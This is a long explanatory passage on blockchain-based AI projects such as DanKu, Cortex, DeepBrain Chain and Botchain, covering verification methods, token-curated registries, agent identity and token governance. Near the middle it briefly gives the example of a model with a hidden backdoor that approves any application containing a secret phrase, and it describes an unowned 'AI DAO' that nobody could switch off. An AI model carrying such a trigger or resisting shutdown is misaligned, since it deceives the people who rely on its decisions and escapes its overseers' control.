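The bigger commercial problem was that everything sent to the contract was public. If a company paid for a fraud detector, its competitors and the fraudsters could download the same model for free. A late contestant could also copy a rival's parameters, improve them slightly and take the prize. The paper suggests encryption that allows calculations on scrambled data as a possible remedy, but notes that it would make the contract more expensive to run.

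The contract was already expensive. Ethereum measures work in units called gas, for which users pay a fee, and in January 2018 the limit was around 8 million gas per block. Kurtulmus and Daniel found that storing one kilobyte took about 6.07 million. At that rate, storing MNIST, a free, standard dataset of handwritten digits that takes up less than 12 megabytes, would have cost about 275 ether, or $302,500. But their test program wrote one byte at a time, while Ethereum stores data in 32-byte slots. At Ethereum's prices of the time, filling each slot once would have cost about a tenth as much, or some $30,000. The paper recommends keeping large datasets elsewhere.

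The paper describes its demonstration model only as a simple neural network and does not give its size, but Ethereum's gas limit capped how large it could be. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total used at least 8 gas, so a full block had room for at most a million such steps. A basic neural network needs about one step per parameter for each example, so with 20 test examples the largest possible model had 50,000 parameters. The real limit was much lower, because storing and fetching the parameters also used gas. If each parameter took up its own storage slot, one transaction could submit only 400. The image-recognition network that Kurtulmus and Daniel cite as the breakthrough of 2012 had about 60 million parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters would have needed 7,000 full blocks, or nearly a day, to produce roughly one word.

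The launch contest suited these limits because its models took only two inputs, latitude and longitude, and so could be tiny. VentureBeat reported a prize of 3 ether, then worth a little over $2,500, for the best prediction of how people at a given location had voted in the last presidential election.

### Cortex and the cost of repetition

Cortex tried to raise the limit by building a new blockchain for AI. According to a research note by Binance, it sold 60 million CTXC tokens privately in February 2018 for about $32 million. Developers would upload their models to the blockchain, and any smart contract could call them. The fee rose with the model's size and was split between its developer and the miners, who run the computers that add new blocks.

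On Cortex, every full node (a computer that keeps and checks the whole blockchain) would run the model on a graphics processor and compare its result with the others'. HackerNoon's *What Is Cortex solving?*, the project's own account, says that this eliminates the trust problem because the answer no longer comes from an outside party. The claim is fair for the calculation itself, since a cheat would have to get most of the network to accept the same wrong answer.

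The nodes could agree only if honest computers always got exactly the same result, which AI software does not normally guarantee. Computers round off after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different graphics processors add in different orders. A user would never notice, but two nodes would disagree about what belongs in the block. To avoid this, Cortex used an engine called Synapse that calculates only with whole numbers. DanKu did much the same, because Ethereum has no decimal arithmetic. *Enshrine AI into EVM*, a later proposal to add AI to Ethereum, relies on similar methods.

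Repetition is also costly. If one answer takes one cent of computing, a network of 1,000 nodes spends $10 on it. Adding another 1,000 nodes raises the bill to $20 without producing the answer any faster, because the new nodes only repeat the same calculation. With 1,000 nodes, a model that costs a thousandth of a cent to run would cost one cent in total, which somebody might pay for an impartial answer, but at a dollar per run the total is $1,000. Faster processors reduce the cost of each run, but every node still has to repeat it. Each node also needs a copy of the model, so its developer cannot keep it secret.

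The effect shows up even when a blockchain only keeps records. Somy and colleagues, at IBM Research and the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, built a system in which cloud providers trained the models off-chain and the blockchain logged each step. Its capacity fell from about 70 models per second with 12 computers on the blockchain network to about 30 with 24.

Binance's note gives a sensible example of what Cortex could do, which is to run an AI referee for a blockchain game. A referee can be a small model, and all the players have a reason to want rulings that nobody can rig. HackerNoon also lists autonomous driving among the uses, but a car has to react to a pedestrian faster than a worldwide network can agree that one is there.

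### The verifier's dilemma

The argument so far assumes that every node does its share of the checking. By 2015, computer scientists had pointed out that nodes may have little reason to, a problem they called the verifier's dilemma. On a blockchain secured by mining, as Ethereum was until 2022, the miner who adds the next block collects the reward. Checking someone else's block takes time that a miner could spend competing to add the next one. If nearly all blocks are valid, a miner who skips the check gains a small head start and seldom suffers for it, but if many miners skip it, little checking gets done.

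In July 2015, some large groups of Bitcoin miners were building on new blocks before they had fully checked them. One of those blocks turned out to be invalid after they had already added more on top of it, and the network temporarily split. Checking a Bitcoin block takes very little time compared with running an AI model, so miners on Cortex would have been more tempted to skip the check. Kurtulmus and Daniel saw a related danger in DanKu, where miners might refuse to run a large model because it could make them lose the race to add the next block.

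Paying people to find errors does not fully solve the problem. If checking an answer costs $1 and catching a false one earns $50, checking is profitable only when more than one answer in 50 is false. Once the checkers deter cheats, false answers become rarer than that. The checkers then lose money and stop, and cheating becomes profitable again. A reward of $5,000 would keep checking profitable until only one answer in 5,000 was false, but if the reward came from deposits, every honest provider would have to lock up $5,000 to do a job that may be worth a few cents.

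One remedy from the period was to plant false answers and pay a prize to whoever found them, much as airport scanners sometimes show staff an image of a fake weapon. The checkers then always have something to look for. Customers pay for the prizes, so honest work becomes more expensive.

### DeepBrain Chain's inspectors

DeepBrain Chain rented out other people's graphics processors for AI work. Its original plan included AI-based Proof of Contribution, a system that would direct computing power from the network's machines to where users needed it. NEO News Today reported in *DeepBrain Chain's AI mining stations pre order* that the project would release 500 million DBC tokens a year to machine owners for the first five years, 350 million of them for computing power. Owners who are paid for offering computing power have a reason to exaggerate how much they have.

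The project's later system relies on a committee. DeepBrain Chain's *DBC On-chain committee* explains that members check the configuration of each new machine and report it to the blockchain. If a renter complains of a fault and the committee confirms it, the network penalizes the machine. New members join by a vote. Members earn rewards for their work and can lose part of a deposit if they do it badly.

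This checks much less than DanKu or Cortex did. The committee can confirm that a machine has the processor its owner advertised and that it works, but not that any particular calculation was correct. That may be enough for renting whole machines, because renters install their own software and can see whether it runs. It also takes far less work, since a few people inspect a machine once instead of a thousand computers repeating every job. Renters still have to trust the owner, who physically controls the machine, not to copy their data or interfere with the work.

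The penalties may also have become too small to matter. DeepBrain Chain's *The committee handles the machine on-chain request* lists a minimum deposit of 20,000 DBC for a committee member. By June 2026, all 10 billion tokens together were worth about $1.75 million, according to CoinGecko's *DeepBrain Chain*. At that price, the minimum deposit was worth about $3.50.

### What became of the three projects

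DanKu seems to have ended within months. The code repository, Algorithmia's *Danku* (2017), shows no changes after July 2018, and its documentation does not list the contest's winner. DataRobot later bought Algorithmia for its software for running companies' AI models, which is unrelated to blockchains (DataRobot, 2021). As an experiment, DanKu did what its makers intended. Algorithmia's chief executive, Diego Oppenheimer, told VentureBeat at the launch that it was possible and "was done once with real code", and he believed that no one had run a neural network on Ethereum before. Nobody outside the company had bought a token because of it.

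Cortex's main network opened on 26 June 2019, according to Coinspeaker's *AI Goes Full Blockchain with Cortex MainNet Launch* (2019), a sponsored announcement. Cortex therefore delivered working software, and the team maintained it for years. The main code repository, Cortex Foundation's *CortexTheseus* (2018), shows a change on 8 April 2025. On the same day, Binance (2025) announced it would stop trading the token, after a user vote and a review of factors including the team's commitment. BitcoinWorld's *Critical Update* (2025) reported that the South Korean exchange Bithumb planned to drop the token that December. In June 2026, CryptoRank's *Latest Cortex News and Social Media Feed* listed it at about $0.0009, more than 99.8% below the private sale price. At that price, all the tokens Cortex can ever issue would be worth about $275,000. None of these records shows how often anyone ran a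 model on Cortex, which would measure the technology better than the price does.

DeepBrain Chain took longer than planned. Unlock Blockchain reported in 2018 that the project's main network was due by the end of that year. According to an announcement by DeepBrain Chain, a computing network did open then, but the project's own blockchain did not launch until May 2021, and open rental of graphics processors through it began in November 2021. In the same announcement, DeepBrain Chain claims more than 20,000 AI developers as users, at over 500 universities. There is no independent count, and the announcement does not include the number of paying customers.

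Most other projects, like SingularityNET, had kept the AI off-chain from the start, and Mafrur (2025) found that many of the leading AI token projects still rely heavily on off-chain computation. This leaves the buyer still unable to check that the AI has done the work.

### Current methods

Researchers have since looked for ways to run a model once, off-chain, and then convince other people that the provider ran it correctly.

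| Method | Extra computing | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several providers do the same job | One full run for each provider | That the providers are not working together |
| Dispute game | Little, unless someone objects | That at least one honest person is checking |
| Trusted hardware | Usually a few percent | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Roughly a thousand times the original work, or more | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

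The simplest method is to give the same job to a few providers. Three runs cost three times as much as one, but far less than a thousand. The startup Crynux proposes this for its own network in *A Practical Verification Mechanism for Decentralized GPU Sharing*, with two conditions. The customer's input must not be confidential, because several strangers will see it, and the task must give the same result every time. The first condition rules out patient records and most business data. Anonymity is another problem, because three accounts may belong to one person.

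In a dispute game, a provider posts an answer with a deposit, and anyone may challenge it within a fixed period. If challenged, the two sides compare their results halfway through the calculation. If they disagree there, the error is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. They keep halving the disputed part until one step remains, and the blockchain runs only that step to see who is right. A calculation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. *Enshrine AI into EVM* describes a version for AI called opML. This method can handle large models because the blockchain never runs the whole model. But the buyer has to wait for the challenge period to end before relying on the answer, and the verifier's dilemma still applies, since somebody has to rerun the model to know whether to challenge the answer.

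Trusted hardware is faster. The processor has a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and it signs a statement of which program ran there. This also keeps the customer's data private, which repetition cannot do. In a 2024 test on Nvidia's H100 processors by Phala, a blockchain company that sells such computing, the secure mode slowed most typical language model requests by less than 7%. The main weakness is that someone with physical access to the machine can attack it. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted the secret signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This may not worry a bank much if it rents from a large cloud company with guarded buildings, but it matters more on strangers' machines, which the token projects wanted to use.

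Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of hardware. The provider runs the model and also produces a short certificate that the calculation was correct, which can keep the model's parameters secret. Allen and colleagues explain that checking the certificate usually takes far less work than repeating the calculation, and that the chance of forging one is negligible. Producing the certificate is slow, however. In 2024 a team at the University of Waterloo reported that its system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, while a good graphics processor needs about a second or less for the run itself. That model is far larger than DanKu's few hundred or few thousand parameters, but 15 minutes is too long to wait for each step of a conversation, and the leading models of 2026 are almost certainly much larger still.

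People who work on these proofs say the same. *AZR* calls them far too slow and expensive for interactive use with large language models. Crynux, which had worked on them for a long time, says speed is the bottleneck for large networks. According to a September 2025 post in Inference Labs' *Media Room*, a co-founder of the company, which sells such proofs, explained in a talk a few weeks earlier why proving a full model was "hitting practical limits". All three were promoting alternatives of their own, so they had some reason to stress the problem, but the measured times support their claim.

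Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, call this a trilemma, in which a decentralized system cannot combine strong guarantees, quick answers and low cost. They propose using trusted hardware for speed, with a dispute process as a fallback. *AZR* would vary the strength of the check with the risk. Both approaches seem reasonable, since few people would pay for a mathematical proof that a chatbot wrote a poem, but a contract that moves a million dollars on a model's advice might justify one.

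### A correct run and a correct answer

Even a perfect proof would show only that a certain program, given a certain input, produced a certain output. Allen and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that should stop at stop signs. A proof can show that the car's program processed the images it received, but not that the program recognizes stop signs reliably. If someone has tampered with the camera, the program will process false images and the proof will still be valid. Similarly, a system that uses outside data can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

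Cortex offered this kind of guarantee. If a developer uploaded a bad credit-scoring model, a thousand nodes would agree on the same bad scores. A model with a hidden flaw, such as one that approves any application containing a secret phrase, would also pass, because the program is written to approve those applications. DanKu's contract instead measured how well each model did on examples the contestants had not seen. That is evidence of quality, but only for cases like those in the test, and a handful of test examples would be very unlikely to include the secret phrase.

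Proof of a correct run is still useful to a customer who suspects that a provider has quietly switched to a cheaper model. It can also show a hospital that the model answering its questions is the same one an independent laboratory tested thoroughly, though the laboratory still has to find out whether the model gives safe advice.

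## Could a blockchain tell people which AI agents to trust?

Checking an AI's work does little to help a customer who does not know whose AI it is. A program that contacts a bank, supposedly on behalf of an account holder, might belong to a thief. In 2017 the Boston startup Talla began Botchain, a project to give such programs an identity that people and other programs could check.

Unlike most token issuers, Talla already had a product, a chat assistant that answered questions for business teams. By June 2017 it had 17 employees and had raised $12.3 million, according to Xconomy's *Talla Gets $8.3M, Led by Glasswing, to Build Chatbots for Enterprises*. That November, Talla reported more than 2,500 installations of its bots in *Leading Artificial Intelligence Startup Announces Further Innovation* (2017), the press release that announced Botchain's token sale.

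### An identity for every bot

Rob May, Talla's chief executive, explained the design in a July interview with Software Engineering Daily (2018). He modelled it on the certificate system for websites, in which a certificate authority such as Comodo checks that an applicant controls a web address and issues a digital certificate that browsers look for. May wanted the same for bots, by which he meant anything from a chatbot to a physical robot, as long as it made decisions and changed on its own. He proposed putting the register of bots on a blockchain because he did not want Amazon or Facebook to own it.

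Each bot would have a blockchain address with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can sign messages, and anyone can check that a signature matches the address. An impostor without the key could not pass for a bot whose address the bank already knew. But anyone can create an address in seconds, so somebody would still have to establish which company each address belonged to.

Botchain gave this job to curators. May suggested that a curator might ask a company for its incorporation papers and the driver's licenses of its three largest stockholders, then have the company add code that made the bot answer a test command. The curator would submit the application to a "curation council", whose members could challenge it. Curators would earn Botcoin, the project's token, from a reserve that May called a vault.

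These are sensible checks, but certificate authorities and banks already did much the same without a blockchain. The checks also show who owns a bot, not whether it behaves well. Web certificates had the same limitation. By 2019 more than half of the phishing sites that the Anti-Phishing Working Group counted had valid certificates, because a certificate shows only that the holder controls the web address, and a thief can register one.

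May argued that having many curators would make them expensive to bribe. If one curator would approve a bad bot for $100,000, he reasoned, 15 would cost $1.5 million. That is true only if all 15 must approve. If a majority is enough, bribing eight would cost $800,000.

He also blamed the credit rating agencies for the financial crisis, because they had a business reason to give favorable ratings. Botchain's curators would have faced a similar incentive, since the vault paid out when a bot joined the list. May suggested, though, that the vault could also reward challenges.

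### How a token-curated registry works

May called Botchain a token-curated registry, a list whose entries token holders accept or remove by voting, with deposits at risk. The basic design comes from Mike Goldin's *Token-Curated Registries 1.0*. In theory, companies will want to be on a list people trust and will have to buy tokens to apply. That demand raises the value of holders' tokens, so holders should keep the list good.

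Suppose a company called Acme applies to list its bot and deposits 100 tokens. If nobody objects within a set period, the bot joins the list. A token holder who suspects the bot is an impostor can match the deposit, which triggers a vote. Holders submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so nobody can copy the early voters. Each token counts as one vote.

Suppose token holders vote 600 tokens against Acme and 400 for it. Acme's bot stays off the list, and Acme loses its deposit. Goldin made the division of that deposit adjustable. At 50%, the challenger gets back their own 100 tokens plus 50 of Acme's, and the winning voters share the other 50 in proportion to their votes.

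In the original design, losing voters keep their tokens. *When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?* notes that some later versions take tokens from them to discourage careless voting. The last column below assumes a 10% penalty, with the forfeited tokens split among the winning voters.

| Participant | Original design | With a 10% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Acme | loses 100 | loses 100 |
| Challenger | gains 50 | gains 50 |
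| Holder who voted 60 tokens against Acme | gains 5 | gains 9 |
| Holder who voted 60 tokens for Acme | no change | loses 6 |

Only tokens used to vote count toward the result. In this example, Acme could have won by buying 201 more tokens and voting for itself with them, even if millions of other tokens existed. At $2.50 each, a price Talla later set for Botcoin, they would have cost about $500. Under the original rules, Acme could then have resold them.

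### Why voters follow the majority

The smart contract can count votes but cannot check whether Acme's bot is an impostor, so it pays whoever voted with the majority. *When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?* describes the usual theory of how people vote under such a rule, which relies on Schelling points. A Schelling point is an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, two people who have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place might both go to Grand Central Station. The truth is a natural Schelling point when it is easy to see, but when it takes work to discover, voters may do better by guessing what the others will say.

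Suppose that a holder with 60 tokens investigates Acme's bot and finds that it is a fake, but the application looks respectable and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the others will accept it. Assume that she gains 9 tokens if she votes with the winning side and loses 6 if she votes with the losing side, whichever side wins. A vote to accept is then worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 6 = 6 tokens on average, and a vote to reject is worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 6 = −3 tokens. Voting honestly leaves her 9 tokens worse off on average than voting to accept, and the contract does not reward the afternoon she spent on research.

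The sums involved could be tiny. adChain, a list of websites for advertisers, was one registry of this kind already running in public. MarTech's *MetaX launches a blockchain-based whitelist of websites* reported that adChain's tokens sold for 6 cents and that a challenge required a deposit of at least 100 tokens, or $6. At that price, the 9 tokens a successful voter gains in the example are worth 54 cents, which pays for about a minute of a professional's time.

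*Token-Curated Registries, the Uses and Exploits* warns that the design may fail when voters have to do substantial research to vote well. Botchain's checks required such work, and they also relied on documents such as driver's licenses, which a company would hardly want to show to every token holder. Most voters would therefore have had to take the curator's word.

A game-theoretic analysis, *Token Curated Registries* (2018), models a candidate, a challenger and a group of voters who gain or lose tokens depending on the result. Under some conditions, the candidate's quality determines the outcome. Under others, unanimous acceptance and unanimous rejection are both stable. In the example above, a voter who is alone in rejecting Acme loses 6 tokens, as does a voter who is alone in accepting it. Nobody gains by switching alone, so the same bot could end up on the list or off it.

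Over many votes, the rule can also drive out well-informed voters, the people a registry needs most. *Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism* (2018) uses a simpler model in which voters on the losing side lose everything they staked on that vote and the winners share the whole pot. If ten voters stake 10 tokens each and split seven to three, each winner gets back about 14.3 tokens and each loser gets nothing. A well-informed voter with 30 tokens would have nothing left to stake, and so could no longer vote, after three votes in which she was right and the majority was wrong. The paper proposes giving new tokens to everyone who votes. In its simulations, this improved the list over time if enough of the voters were well informed at the start.

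Bribery can also be cheaper than May's calculation suggests. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a method that may cost the briber nothing. Acme promises to pay 16 tokens to each 60-token holder who votes for its bot, but only if the bot loses. A holder who votes for the bot gains 9 tokens if it wins and 10 if it loses (the bribe of 16 minus the penalty of 6). A holder who votes against it gains 9 if it loses and forfeits 6 if it wins. Voting for the bot is therefore better whatever the others do. If everyone follows this reasoning, the bot wins unanimously and Acme owes nothing. Holders must believe the promise, but Acme can ensure that by locking the money in a smart contract.

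Talla had little practical experience to go on. *Token Curated Registries* (Jain and Applebaum, 2018), a note for the crypto investment firm Multicoin Capital, found a few such registries live on Ethereum and more than a dozen projects considering one, but none at "any meaningful scale". Crites, Maller and colleagues (2020) found in *Reputable List Curation from Decentralized Voting* that existing designs still lacked strong or provable security and privacy. They set out to treat the problem formally, which suggests they thought the idea worth repairing.

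### What a hash can prove

Botchain's other function, the audit trail, did not depend on votes. When a bot booked a trip or shared a document, it would write a hash of the record to the blockchain, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Talla Ignites New Frontiers with Blockchain Platform for A.I. Security* (2017). A hash is the same kind of fingerprint that links a blockchain's blocks, and changing even one character of the record produces a completely different hash.

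Suppose a lender's bot logs the entry "Application 381, income $48,000, declined". The lender keeps the entry private and puts only its hash on the blockchain. A year later an auditor asks for the log and computes the hash again. If someone has changed the income to $28,000 to make the refusal look justified, the two hashes will not match. If they do match, the auditor knows that this exact entry existed when the lender recorded the hash.

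When the interviewer pressed May on such a loan system, May imagined a lender that is sued for racial discrimination. The lender deletes the applicants' race from the applications it rejected, then tells the court that race was never a factor. The hashes would expose the deletion. This is a real benefit, because people are usually tempted to alter records after something has gone wrong.

The interviewer then asked how auditors would know that the lender had trained its model on the data it hashed. May answered that no audit has perfect evidence, since people forge receipts and signatures too, and that Botchain would only make fraud harder. He conceded that if a company recorded false data from the beginning, "that's not a problem that we can solve".

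The log may also be incomplete. A lender that makes 10,000 decisions and hashes only 9,600 of them will pass every comparison, because the auditor has no hash for the missing 400. One remedy would be to give each applicant a receipt to look up in the log later. Botchain could have offered these receipts, but a lender can also send them by email.

A complete and truthful log may still not reveal discrimination. The interviewer pointed out that a model can use an applicant's neighborhood as a stand-in for race if 95% of its residents are of one race, and a human auditor might not notice. May replied that interpreting models was not Botchain's goal. He compared Botchain to double-entry bookkeeping, which gives auditors a record but leaves the judgment to them. This was a reasonable claim, and much narrower than telling people which bots to trust.

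Even a hash can reveal private information if the record is short, since a computer can hash all of the roughly 36,500 birth dates in a century almost instantly and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to the record before hashing it, as in the DanKu contest, would prevent this. May suggested that a city's chatbot record only that it had collected a birth date, not the date or its hash.

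The interviewer also asked why a central database could not hold the hashes. May agreed that it could, and that with timestamps and a locking mechanism "you actually don't need a blockchain". He saw an advantage in Ethereum because the people running it had no interest in any particular bot's record and so no reason to change it. That is a fair argument for using an existing blockchain, but not for creating a new token. A company can combine a day's log into one hash and post it to Bitcoin or Ethereum for a small fee. The timestamping company Surety has done something similar since 1995 by publishing hashes in the New York Times.

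The certificate system that May took as his model had already adopted such logs. From the spring of 2018, Google's Chrome browser required new website certificates to appear in the public logs of a system called Certificate Transparency. Several organizations run these logs without a blockchain or a token, using hashes that let outsiders detect whether an operator has removed or changed an entry.

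### The sale and the partners

Talla changed the terms of its token sale at least once before the public could buy.

| Source | Tokens | Price | Value of all tokens at that price | Timing of the public sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Magazine, 2017 | 30 million in total | $5 | $150 million | Early 2018 |
| CryptoSlate's listing | 40 million in total, 22 million for investors | $2.50 | $100 million | From 1 October 2018 |
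| May, in 2018 | About $20 million worth still to sell | Not given | $80 million to $100 million | Late 2018 or early 2019 |

The second row comes from CryptoSlate's *BotChain*, whose figures are not quite consistent. At $2.50 each, 22 million tokens come to $55 million, but the listing gives a hard cap of $40 million. Discounts for early buyers might explain the difference. Talla had also warned in its launch release that the terms could change, and projects had good reason to lower their prices as the market fell in 2018.

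May gave the third set of figures to International Business Times and based his valuation on 19 partners that had signed up. He said that if all of them fully adopted Botchain, it would reach 400 million users and 50,000 developers and record billions of bot transactions a month. But he also said that "as of right now nobody is rolled out", and guessed that the rollout would take 12 to 18 months.

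The 400 million were people who already used the partners' products. ChannelE2E had earlier reported nearly the same total for a first group of partners, which included the bot platforms Gupshup and Botkit. Most of these people had probably never heard of Botchain. Talla had set aside 20% of the tokens for partnerships and related projects, so signing up may have cost a partner little and might even have earned it tokens. A partner's listing was therefore weak evidence that it would connect its bots.

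In a 2021 filing with the SEC, Talla listed its private fundraising over the previous three years. The only item involving tokens was a June 2018 sale of warrants, or rights to buy tokens later, for $407,035, about 2% of the $20 million that May hoped to raise. The total may have been higher, because the list would leave out earlier sales and perhaps any made by the subsidiary that Talla had set up for Botchain. There appears to be no public record of a completed public sale, and CryptoSlate's page has no price history.

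In October 2018, by contrast, Talla raised $3.3 million by selling shares. A share gave its owner part of Talla, including any money Botchain might earn for it, while a token could be used only on a network that Talla was free to abandon. May told Software Engineering Daily that money from token sales counted as revenue and went through Talla's accounts, much like advance payment for a service.

### Did Botchain outlive Talla?

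"Talla can go away tomorrow and Botchain would still live on", May told International Business Times. He had some grounds for this, because much of the code was open source and Botchain's first application had been running on Ethereum since May 2018, as Ngo reported in *New Blockchain Platform BotChain Aims to Install Trust*. The team planned to add the identity and audit services in November 2018, but no public record seems to show that these services launched.

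Talla outlasted Botchain. In an April 2019 press release, Talla (2019) described itself as an AI and automation platform for customer support. Neither the release nor the business plan in Talla's 2021 filing mentions Botchain. By the time of the filing, Talla had 12 employees and a new chief executive. May remained Talla's executive chair but had become a partner at PJC, a venture capital firm that had invested in the company.

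The exact date of Botchain's end is unknown, since companies do not always announce that they have dropped a project. Its smart contracts are presumably still on Ethereum, which does not delete old contracts, so May was perhaps right in that narrow sense. But a registry also needs people to keep checking its entries, because bots change owners and companies lose their keys. Talla had expected an outside community to take over this work, and there is no sign that one did.

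Talla's own finances were weak. Its revenue grew 28% in 2020, but only to $404,511. It ended that year with $613,300 in cash, enough for three or four months at its spending rate of about $180,000 a month. New investors had paid about 16 cents a share in January 2020, compared with 69 cents in October 2018. Public records don't clearly show what happened to Talla after the 2021 filing.

### Agent identity since 2025

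May had admitted to International Business Times that bot identity was "not a hair on fire problem today". The problem became more urgent once AI companies released agents that browse websites and buy things for their users. An online shop that blocks all bots to keep out thieves now risks turning away customers too.

The simplest answer is for bots to sign their requests. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare promoted a method called Web Bot Auth, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, began work on it. A bot's operator publishes a public key on its own website. The bot signs each request with the matching secret key and includes an expiry time, so a thief cannot copy the signature and use it later. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. This gives much the same proof of identity as a Botchain address,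 but it relies on web addresses, which companies already have.

OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent this way. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can check such signatures for its customers. Web Bot Auth gained a large potential reach within months because a few big companies added it to services people already used, whereas Botchain had needed thousands of bot makers to join a new system.

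Payment networks added approval by a central company. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth and lets a merchant check that Visa has approved the agent. Mastercard also registers agents and issues them "agentic tokens", which stand in for a card number and are unrelated to blockchain tokens. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, records what a customer has authorized in a signed digital document.

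Visa says that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents by December 2025, a tiny number for a network that handles hundreds of millions of payments a day. More than 60 organizations supported Google's protocol at its launch, but like Botchain's 19 partners, they were supporters and not yet users. Visa and Google have far more power than Talla had to turn supporters into users.

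In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on a possible project about their identity and authorization. The proposal drew mainly on login and access standards that companies already use, such as OAuth, which lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. It focused on agents inside organizations, where an employer can decide what each agent may do without a vote by strangers.

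The closest successor to Botchain is ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase published in August 2025. It has three registries. The first identifies each agent with a non-fungible token that links to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. The second stores feedback from customers. The third stores the results of independent checks of agents' work, which could use methods such as trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs.

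Unlike a token-curated registry, ERC-8004 lets anyone register an agent without a vote by token holders, and users decide for themselves whose feedback to believe. It has no currency of its own, and users pay Ethereum's normal fees. The registries opened on Ethereum's main network in January 2026, and trackers counted tens of thousands of entries within a few months. As with Ocean's nodes, one person can create many entries, so these figures do not show how many agents had customers.

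| System | Who vouches for the agent | Needs a blockchain? | Needs its own token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botchain | Curators and token holders | Yes, as designed | Yes, as designed |
| Web Bot Auth | The owner of a web address | No | No |
| Visa and Mastercard | The payment network | No | No |
| NIST's proposed project | The organization that runs the agent | No | No |
| ERC-8004 | Customers and independent checkers | Yes | No |
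| Fetch.ai's Almanac | The agent's own registration | Yes | Yes, for fees |

A blockchain is most useful here when agents from different companies need a shared record and the companies can't agree on one company to keep it. This was May's original argument, and ERC-8004 tests it without requiring anyone to buy a new token. Deciding which agents deserve trust is still the harder problem. ERC-8004 warns that someone can use fake accounts to inflate an agent's reputation, and that registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

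## Did token holders govern the projects?

Many of the tokens were supposed to give their holders votes as well as pay for services. People who bought SingularityNET's tokens were to help direct its network, and Ocean set aside about half of its tokens for a community that would decide how to spend them. Such votes matter only if the people who run the software and hold the money have to follow them.

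### What the founders promised

In a 2016 essay, Trent McConaghy, who later co-founded Ocean, described "AI DAOs", AI systems that would run on a blockchain and control their own money. In his example, an art program would generate an image, register it on a blockchain, sell copies for cryptocurrency, and spend the income on making more. The program would have no owner, and nobody could switch it off if it ran on enough computers.

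No human, including token holders, would govern such a system in its pure form. The system was also impractical, because the model would have to run off-chain and whoever rented the server could turn it off.

SingularityNET planned for its foundation to run the network at first and for token votes to decide more over time. In 2021 it asked AGI holders to approve a second phase. According to AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano*, the proposal combined a move from Ethereum to the Cardano blockchain, a new stream of tokens, and a step "further toward decentralized governance". Holders had to accept or reject the whole package, even if they wanted more say but no new tokens. The proposal passed with over 90% in favor. More than three years after the token sale, the handover to token holders was still a goal. Holders did later vote on grants in a program called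 Deep Funding, and the community discussed elections to a Supervisory Council.

In an early version of its white paper, Ocean Protocol described OceanDAO as a community-driven fund for software and outreach. Its funding would include revenue from Ocean's apps, the foundation's treasury, and 51% of all OCEAN tokens.

The fund that opened in late 2020 was small. Ocean Protocol's *Introducing OceanDAO* set out a first round in which holders would choose five projects, with one vote per token, and each winner would receive 10,000 OCEAN. The round gave away 50,000 OCEAN in total, about 0.007% of the tokens earmarked for the community. The foundation supplied the money and reserved the right to change the rules. Ocean's team checked proposals before the vote and could exclude any that did not fit Ocean's mission. The foundation and BigchainDB, the company that developed much of Ocean's software,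 promised not to vote, which was sensible because they could probably have outvoted everyone else.

Ocean was open about these limits. It said in its announcement that OceanDAO gave out grants and had no power over the software, and that there were no plans for a DAO that did. Holders who disliked the code could suggest a change or make their own copy. Starting with small sums was also prudent, because thieves had drained about a third of The DAO's money in 2016. But someone who had read only the white paper might have expected the community to control half the tokens.

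| Project | Who could change the code? | Who could spend the treasury? | Who appointed the leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingularityNET | The foundation's developers, while each seller controlled its own AI model | The foundation, apart from grants that holders voted on | The foundation |
| Ocean | Ocean's developers, though anyone could run a modified copy | The foundation and the people with keys to the community wallets, apart from grants that holders voted on | The foundation |
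| ASI Alliance | Each member's own developers | Each member separately | The three founding projects |

The SEC described a similar arrangement in its 2017 findings on The DAO. Holders could vote, but only on proposals approved by "curators", whom The DAO's promoters had picked. The SEC concluded that the votes gave holders no meaningful control.

### The votes to merge

In March 2024 Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean proposed to merge their tokens and form the ASI Alliance. According to *Three-Body Problem* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, SingularityNET required approval from a supermajority of its token holders, Fetch.ai held three votes, and Ocean joined without asking its holders. SingularityNET gave each AGIX token one vote, whether it was on Ethereum or Cardano.

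Fetch.ai's vote results are on its blockchain. The figures below come from *ASI-01* (2024), *ASI-02* (2024) and *ASI-03* (2024), pages on Valopers, a service that tracks such votes.

| Question | FET in favor | FET against | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn FET into ASI (2–7 April) | 247.0 million | 0.46 million | 44.81% |
| Merge AGIX into ASI (8–13 April) | 240.8 million | 1.08 million | 43.79% |
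| Merge OCEAN into ASI (8–13 April) | 241.0 million | 0.59 million | 43.74% |

More than 99% of the votes were in favor each time, but turnout only just exceeded the required 40% of staked tokens. By these figures, about 552 million FET were staked out of a total supply of about 1.15 billion, so the yes votes represented a little over a fifth of the supply. The last vote would have failed if supporters with about 21 million FET had not voted.

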